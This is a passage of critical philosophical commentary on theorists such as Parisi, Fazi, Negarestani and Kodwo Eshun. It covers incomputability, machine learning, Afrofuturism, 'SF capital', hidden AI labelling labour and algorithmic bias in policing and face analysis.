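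Parisi might answer that she was never doing mathematics. She calls Chaitin's idea "speculatively productive", and her sympathetic readers treat it that way. Webb (2026), in *Thinking Softly with Incomputability*, takes soft thought as a basis for new, "alien" kinds of learning that would use chance and incompleteness. Webb dates Omega to 2006, about thirty years too late, but concedes that the halting problem has had little influence on many of the people who develop large language models. Webb also quotes the media theorist Alexander Galloway, who writes that incomputability is "defined more by the limits to computation" than by a set of positive capacities. Webb offers this in support of Parisi, but it works better as an objection, because a limit on what programs can do is not an ability they have.

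M. Beatrice Fazi, who has written with Parisi, developed a more careful version of the argument in *Contingent Computation* (2018), which Díaz Alva explains at length in *Technics and Contingency* (2023). Fazi looks for unpredictability in programs that are working exactly as they should, while others usually look for it in glitches or in the messy world in which computers operate. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there is always another axiom to add. Turing's machine, likewise, can always take another step. Fazi concludes that computation deals in quantities that "cannot be fully counted", and she gives this endlessness the role that pure possibilities have in Whitehead's philosophy.

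Fazi's argument doesn't depend on outputs growing, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks calculation could in principle settle every question. Her conclusion about individual programs is harder to accept, because a program that has halted took a finite number of steps, and an unprovable statement doesn't automatically become an axiom.

Díaz Alva distinguishes three meanings of contingency in computing: a machine may be unstable, its results may be unpredictable, or it may create something new. Turing's proof supports the second, since no general method can predict what every program will do. Fazi and Parisi want the third, and rely on Whitehead for it. Díaz Alva also discusses the media theorist Mark Hansen, who finds novelty in sensors that add new data to the world. Hansen's version is compatible with the limit on information because the new information comes from outside the program,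 whereas Parisi wanted a source within it.

The second sense has practical consequences. Because of the halting problem, no regulator could have a procedure that correctly predicts the behaviour of every trading program anyone might write. This makes oversight harder, but inspectors can still test particular programs, require designs that are easier to check, or impose a time limit after which any program stops.

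### Machine learning

In *Reprogramming Decisionism* (2017), Parisi turns from programs in general to systems that learn from data. She begins with post-truth politics and what she calls "technological decisionism", a preference for quick, clear decisions over correct ones. She then describes how machine reasoning has changed. Older systems deduced results from rules, and later ones worked by induction, finding patterns in many cases. She thinks that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has begun to form hypotheses. Her example is RankBrain, a part of Google's search engine that uses related words and earlier searches to guess what an unfamiliar query means. Parisi calls this "reasoning through and with uncertainty".

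This account is more promising than the one based on Omega. Learning systems handle cases that nobody wrote rules for, and they continually take in new information. But Parisi still calls their uncertainty "incomputable", which is wrong. A search engine might compute a 70 per cent chance that "jaguar" means the car and a 30 per cent chance that it means the animal. By contrast, no algorithm can compute Omega, however much data it has.

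She also says that these systems preserve randomness instead of correcting errors, but back-propagation, the training method she describes, is designed to reduce a network's errors. Engineers sometimes add noise during training because it can help the network handle unfamiliar cases, and they keep the noise only if it reduces mistakes.

Parisi recognises that learning systems can repeat the prejudices in their data and help the powerful to target whole populations, problems that become central to her work after 2020. In 2017 she nevertheless insists that what machines might think goes beyond what they are used for. "Critical Computation" (2019) continues this inquiry in discussion with the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, who had argued that cognition extends well beyond consciousness. By then Parisi's case depends less on a number that no machine can compute and more on how machines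 draw inferences, which researchers can at least examine.

### Parisi, Land and Negarestani

Parisi's 2015 essay ends with "a purposeless and automated intelligence", a phrase that could have come from Land. She keeps his claim that intelligence does not need persons, although the essay doesn't cite him. Positive feedback, which drives everything in Land's account, matters much less in hers because she thinks novelty arises within calculation. Land treats capital and AI as one process, whereas Parisi argues that capitalism exploits automated thought but cannot contain it. In 2017 she asks how people might turn instrumental reasoning towards different aims, a question that would make little sense if human purposes could not steer anything.

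Parisi improves on Land by separating AI from capital, but incomputability is a poor reason for doing so. Owners can profit from something without being able to predict it. Insurers make money without knowing which houses will burn down, and a trading firm can sell or switch off a program it doesn't fully understand. Parisi and Portanova had ended their 2011 essay by warning of a form of power that makes money from software's capacity for new ideas. The later essay repeats the warning but concludes that capital cannot contain this capacity.

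Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher and later collaborator of Land's circle, starts from reasoning instead. Pasquinelli, in *Alleys of Your Mind*, the collection that includes Parisi's 2015 essay and one by Negarestani, describes a debate between readers of Whitehead, who find agency in matter and technical objects, and readers of the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who put reason first. Negarestani is in the second group. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) he argues that intelligence requires norms, shared standards by which a thinker can be right or wrong and can give reasons. A parrot may learn to squawk "red" at red things without grasping that red things are coloured or that "red" rules out "green". A machine could in principle learn to reason this way, since nothing in the account requires a human body. Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) prefers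 this position to Land's because it offers something to build, while Land offers only the dissolution of the human subject. Unlike Land and Parisi, Negarestani also gives a reason for denying that a market crash, however unpredictable, is a thought. But his demanding standard may exclude infants and most animals, and it leaves the hard question of how anyone would tell whether a machine that produces good reasons understands them.

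## Kodwo Eshun, and later Parisi, on race, machines and the selling of the future

Kodwo Eshun writes about turntables, samplers and drum machines, and the DJs and producers who use them. *More Brilliant than the Sun* (1998) follows Black music from the electric jazz of the late 1960s through funk, hip hop and Detroit techno to drum and bass. Eshun argues that this music is a kind of thinking that machines and bodies do together, and that it gave Black musicians a way out of a definition of "the human" that had never included them. He explains much of this in "Motion Capture", an interview that is much easier to follow than the book's chapters. The CCRU printed it in 1997, and Eshun reprinted it in the book.

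### Sonic fiction

When a record has no words, listeners make more of the title, the label and the picture on the sleeve. Eshun calls the ideas and imagined worlds that come with a record its "sonic fiction". The Detroit group Drexciya, for example, made instrumental techno and asked in their sleeve notes whether pregnant women whom slave traders threw into the Atlantic could have given birth to babies that never needed air. Track titles such as "Bubble Metropolis" hint at the country these descendants built on the seabed. Eugene Brennan, in *Hermeticism Contra Hermeneutics*, notices that Eshun claims to dislike interpretation and yet gets a whole geography out of a few titles. That is a fair point, although Drexciya surely wanted listeners to do the same.

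Eshun also treats musicians as theorists. He thinks nobody needs the philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain the funk musician George Clinton, because Clinton had his own theory of the mixing desk, "mixadelics", by 1979. When the jazz bandleader Sun Ra said he came from Saturn, Eshun insists, "he really did come from Saturn". But Eshun also says he deliberately exaggerates until the reader gets annoyed, so not every sentence should be read as a factual claim.

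### From a drummer's break to a rhythm nobody played

Eshun's best case for thinking by machine starts with a drum break, the passage in a record where the melody stops and the rhythm continues. In a famous one, from "Amen, Brother" (1969) by the American soul group the Winstons, the drummer Gregory Coleman plays alone for four bars, or about seven seconds.

In the 1970s the New York DJs Kool Herc and Grandmaster Flash began to isolate breaks like this. A DJ with two copies of a record can play the break on one turntable while winding the other copy back to the start of the break. Switching between them keeps seven seconds of drumming going for as long as people want to dance.

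A sampler, which stores sound as numbers, allows much more. If a producer cuts one bar of the break into eight equal slices, playing them in the order 1-2-3-4-5-6-7-8 reproduces Coleman's bar, but the order 1-2-1-2-5-5-3-8 makes one he never played. With repeats allowed, there are 8^8, or nearly 17 million, possible orders. The producer can also speed the break up from about 137 beats a minute to 170, which on a simple sampler raises the pitch by almost four semitones. At that speed, triggering a single snare slice eight times per beat produces about 23 strokes a second. The fastest drummers manage about 20 with both hands, and their strokes vary slightly, while the sampler's are identical.

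Eshun compares this with motion capture in film, where technicians fix lights to a performer's joints, record how the lights move and apply the movement to a figure that has no body. In his account, the DJs did the same to the drummer on vinyl before anyone had the digital equipment. The comparison works well because the recording keeps Coleman's touch and timing, but they no longer depend on what his arms can do.

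Eshun concludes that rhythm has its own intelligence. People dancing to drum and bass often follow a pattern with their feet before they can describe it, and he suggests that the head may be "lagging quite far behind" the body. In the book he calls the network of machines, records and dancers the "futurhythmachine" and says of its patterns, "It's cleverer than you or me".

Eshun is right that people do a lot of skilled work without deliberating, and dancing is a good example. But the sampler has no means of sorting good orders from bad among the 17 million. A producer listens and picks one, and later a crowd dances to it or doesn't. Eshun's own account of accidents fits this better than his talk of clever machines. He says that many key sounds began as errors, and that producers "nurture" a bug until it becomes a style. So the machine supplies variations and people select among them. If that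 is an intelligence, people are a working part of it, whereas Land pictures humans as a drag on the circuit.

Eshun says less about who gets paid. He praises Jamaica's lack of copyright because it let rhythms recombine freely from 1968 onwards. Coleman's seven-second drum break appeared on thousands of records, and he earned no royalties from them.

None of this is about AI in the usual sense, and Eshun has written very little that is. Goldsmiths, the London college where he teaches, lists his publications up to 2024, and none of the titles mentions AI. The closest is "Glissantbot" (2017), about a bot named after the Caribbean writer Édouard Glissant. Other people have done most of the work of applying Eshun's ideas to current AI.

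### Slavery and the posthuman

Eshun thinks "posthuman" means something different to people whose ancestors were property. The word usually refers to a future in which people merge with machines or give way to them. In "Motion Capture" he takes up an idea from the music critics Mark Sinker and Greg Tate, that the events in alien abduction stories had already happened in the slave trade. Strangers came in ships, carried people off to another world and altered them. Owners in America treated the people they bought as equipment, and African Americans were still protesting in the 1960s to have their humanity recognised. Eshun therefore calls the human "a really pointless and treacherous category".

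People have long linked slaves with machines. In *Chimurenga@20*, a conversation with Eshun, the literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei describes how the showman P. T. Barnum exhibited Joice Heth, an enslaved woman, in 1835 as a 161-year-old. When ticket sales fell, Barnum spread a rumour that she was really an automaton, and people found it believable. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Chude-Sokei argues that people now ask the same questions about AI that slaveholders asked about slaves: whether it thinks, whether it has a soul and whether it will revolt. This history helps explain why people ask those questions so readily, but it can't answer them, because they may be reasonable questions about a chatbot even though they were insulting when asked about Heth.

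A more practical objection to Eshun is that the people whom the law had excluded from humanity mostly fought to be included, and inclusion helped them because their rights in court and at the polls depended on being recognised as human. Brennan contrasts the civil rights movement's demand for human rights with Afrofuturism, the movement in Black art and music that uses science fiction to think about slavery and its aftermath. Afrofuturists, he says, invent new worlds instead of asking for recognition in this one. A person in front of a judge doesn't have the musician's option of inventing a new world. Brennan also thinks that Eshun, in his early writing, is so eager to get away from roots that he sometimes loses the history that gives the music its point.

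In *Further Considerations on Afrofuturism*, Eshun (2003) restores much of that history. The essay opens with archaeologists from a future United States of Africa digging up the ruins of our time. He adopts the novelist Toni Morrison's argument that enslaved Africans were "the first moderns", because they experienced the homelessness and dehumanisation that European philosophers later treated as the modern condition. Black intellectuals had answered racist histories by recovering their own past, and many distrusted talk about the future because they saw it as a betrayal of the dead. Eshun wants them to preserve the memory of that past and fight over the future as well.

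### How a forecast can make money and make itself true

Eshun cares about the future because powerful people already use it. He borrows the term "SF capital" (science fiction capital) from Mark Fisher, a critic who had belonged to the CCRU. It describes a positive feedback loop between money and images of the future. A film, a computer simulation or a consultant's report makes some future look likely, investors put money into it, and their money makes it more likely. Eshun is particularly concerned with Africa, which appears in such forecasts mostly as a place of debt, drought and disease.

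A gloomy forecast can work in the same way. Suppose a government owes 10 billion dollars at 5 per cent and pays 500 million a year in interest. An influential report predicts decades of decline. When the loan comes up for renewal, lenders ask for 9 per cent, and the interest rises to 900 million. To cover the extra 400 million, the government closes clinics and leaves roads unrepaired, which slows growth and makes the report look accurate.

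This idea is clearer than Land's invasion from the future, and it applies to ordinary business. *Playing a Minority Forecaster in search of Afrofuturism*, a practitioner's essay on the site Culture Digitally, applies Fisher's term to professional forecasting for corporations and government agencies. Its question is where racial minorities are in the futures these forecasters produce.

But believing a forecast doesn't always make it come true. If a town hears that its river will flood and builds a wall, the forecast helps to prevent the damage it predicted. Other forecasts have no effect. To show SF capital at work, somebody has to trace who believed a prediction and what they did differently, ideally by comparing the country with a similar one that got a more favorable forecast. Eshun doesn't do this, although economists could.

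### Was Eshun an accelerationist?

In an essay for Public Seminar, the media theorist McKenzie Wark calls Eshun's *More Brilliant than the Sun* "in many ways" the original and best text on accelerationism. Wark defines accelerationism as the idea that people can't or shouldn't resist the development of technology and the commodity economy, and should push it harder. Wark separates "Black accelerationism" from the broader category of Afrofuturism, which covers any picture of Black life in other times or on other worlds. In Wark's account, a Black accelerationist turns the old racist comparison of Black people to machines into an advantage. If white society has excluded both from the category of the human, they can abandon that category together, and both whiteness and the human lose their privileged place.

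Eshun offers plenty of support for this. He says that Black culture "alienates itself from the human; it arrives from the future", and he describes hearing a dub plate, a one-off pressing that DJs play months before a record's release, as moving faster than yourself. He also says that early Detroit techno producers sang in the accents of English synthesiser bands because they wanted to be alien in America.

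The economic half of Wark's definition fits Eshun badly. He wants faster rhythms and stranger sounds, but has no programme for markets. In "Motion Capture" he says the big record companies held remixing back, and he describes Underground Resistance, a Detroit techno group, as releasing singles like missiles in a war against "the programmers". By 2003 he is writing about the commercial future as a means of control. He also says that his book is about breaks and cuts, "not the flows", whereas Land describes history as one accelerating curve. The claim to be first is also wrong, since Plant and Land published *Cyberpositive* in 1994, and "Meltdown" opens the same issue of *Abstract Culture* that contains "Motion Capture".

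Eshun also doesn't explain why technology speeds up. e-flux's *Neptune Frost and the Final Future of Afrofuturism* makes this criticism of Afrofuturism in general. It argues that ships and ploughs barely changed for two thousand years after Sophocles praised them, then changed very quickly under capitalism, and that Afrofuturism remains a loose collection of elements unless it can explain why. Land at least proposed an explanation, competition between firms. The label "Black accelerationist" fits Eshun's treatment of the human well but his view of capital poorly.

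### Golems and hidden workers

Parisi took up SF capital in "Golemology, Machines of Flight, and SF Capital" (2021), written with Steve Goodman, the former CCRU member who also makes music as Kode9. The title refers to the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life to protect the community and that then runs out of control. Parisi and Goodman think people keep retelling this story about AI, either as a promise of obedient servants or as a warning of rebellion, and that both versions sell.

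Goodman compares two golems that refuse their orders. The first, from a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, is a Pentagon supercomputer that loses interest in war, lectures on philosophy and finally goes silent. The second is Eshun's futurhythmachine. Goodman adds that companies now package Black musicians' techniques as sample packs and software, a point Eshun had largely left out. He asks whether this is a kind of musical slavery carried on in code. His counterexample is "Godmother", a track by Holly Herndon and Jlin. An AI program called Spawn reworked the rhythms of Jlin, who is Black, in the voice of Herndon, who is white. Goodman considers a cynical reading, but defends the track because both artists agreed to it openly. Consent is a sensible test, and the sampling of Coleman's break would fail it.

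In her half, Parisi argues that SF capital depends on "the human hidden in the loop", the largely unseen workers who train AI systems and correct their mistakes. Her example is an art project by Elisa Giardina Papa about workers who label emotions. In this kind of job, a worker looks at a photograph of a face and picks "happy", "angry" or another word from a fixed list. The company combines several workers' answers and trains a model to reproduce them. Workers have to pick a word even when none fits the face, so the model can recognise only the emotions on the list.

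Most of Parisi's evidence is fiction. She reads Octavia Butler's novel *Mind of My Mind* (1977), in which a telepath breeds and controls other people until his daughter links them together against him, and Jordan Peele's film *Get Out* (2017), in which a white family transplants minds into Black bodies. Both portray ownership vividly, but there is better evidence, such as *Time* magazine's 2023 report that workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

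Even so, "slave labor" is the wrong term for this work. Parisi takes from the Brazilian philosopher Denise Ferreira da Silva the idea that a slave has no legal, economic or political existence. The Kenyan workers had contracts and wages, however bad, and moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in 2023, so by this definition they were exploited employees rather than slaves. This matters because employees have remedies, such as strikes and labour law, that the comparison with slavery obscures.

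### Recursive colonialism

In programming, a recursive function calls itself, so each result depends on an earlier run of the same procedure. Since 2020 Parisi and her collaborators have used the term "recursive colonialism" to describe how automated systems, in their view, repeat and update colonial methods of sorting people.

Parisi and Ferreira da Silva (2021), in *Black Feminist Tools, Critique, and Techno-poethics*, connect this with philosophy. Parisi begins with "Man", the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's term for a European ideal of the human as a rational individual who makes himself. This ideal depends on servants who do the work and supposedly don't think. Nineteenth-century writers said that slaves and machines could carry out tasks but not originate ideas. Parisi sees the same judgement in critics' claim that AI doesn't know what it is doing.

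That is a good reason for suspicion, but a belief with an ugly history can still be true of something new. Enslaved people wrote books and led revolutions, so anyone who looked could see that the judgement on them was false. We have to study language models to find out whether they understand their own sentences.

Parisi rejects two common responses to automation. Some critics fear that algorithms have become the new masters. Others want to take over the machines and free people from work. She counts accelerationists, xenofeminists (who want to use technology to abolish fixed gender roles) and "blaccelerationists" in this second group. Parisi thinks both groups still divide the world into masters and slaves, and that the second only wants to give the machines a better master. She quotes the poet Audre Lorde's warning that only "the most narrow parameters of change" are possible with the tools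 of a racist patriarchy.

This is a change from 2017, when Parisi herself hoped to turn instrumental reasoning towards different aims. Her alternative is "techno-poethics", in which machines would think in ways that neither imitate nor serve Man. She recommends "unorthodox models of computation", including alternative logics, and again looks to the incomputable to break open the old order. But people would have to build these systems and decide what to run on them, which seems a lot like the retooling she objects to.

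Ferreira da Silva answers by taking three philosophy books from her shelf and commenting on a random paragraph from each. One paragraph, from Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit*, is about how a thinking self takes hold of a world. She links this "apprehension" to the colonial seizure of land and people. The word does have both senses, but that doesn't show that a theory of judgement repeats a conquest. She also writes a single existence as 1 + ∞ − ∞, an expression with no definite value in arithmetic, to suggest that a person always exceeds what anyone can count. Like Plant's argument about zero, this use of mathematics illustrates the idea but gives no further reason to believe it.

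Parisi returned to philosophy's own part in the loop in "Recursive Philosophy and Negative Machines" (2022).

### What AI systems can tell us

There is strong support for the modest version of recursive colonialism, which holds that systems trained on an unequal past can reproduce it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police patrolled the north more heavily last year and so recorded 60 offences there and 40 in the south. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to the records sends 60 per cent of them north again. Officers record the crime they see, so the new records repeat the old imbalance. If the software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded offences, the gap grows. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a program of this kind on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. In their simulation, it targeted Black residents at about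 twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal.

Face analysis gives similar evidence. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent. But all three companies then reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women. In a follow-up audit in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that Microsoft's rate had fallen from about 21 per cent to under 2.

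Parisi's stronger claim, that colonial sorting is built into the architecture of computing, is hard to reconcile with that result and with a 2019 study by NIST, the American standards agency. The study found that many face-matching programs confused Asian faces far more often than white ones, but some programs developed in Asia showed no such gap. The most likely explanation is whose faces the developers used for training. Parisi's claim would be more plausible if the gaps kept returning after developers had balanced the data and changed the target, but each ordinary repair that lasts weakens it.

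Parisi also finds signs of escape in AI research, but she misreads the evidence. She describes image-recognition networks that combine a cat with the texture of elephant skin, and concludes that they imagine objects outside any existing category. The image closely matches one that Robert Geirhos and colleagues made for an experiment published in 2019. The researchers, not the network, put the elephant skin on the cat. The network labelled the picture "Indian elephant", a category it already had, because it relied on texture more than shape. When the researchers trained a network on pictures with misleading textures, it relied more on shape.

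Parisi could reply that even a face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone helps the police to follow everyone, and they may follow Black people more. This is a serious objection to the systems, but the harm it describes comes from how the police use them, which voters and councils can change. In 2019, San Francisco barred its police from using facial recognition.
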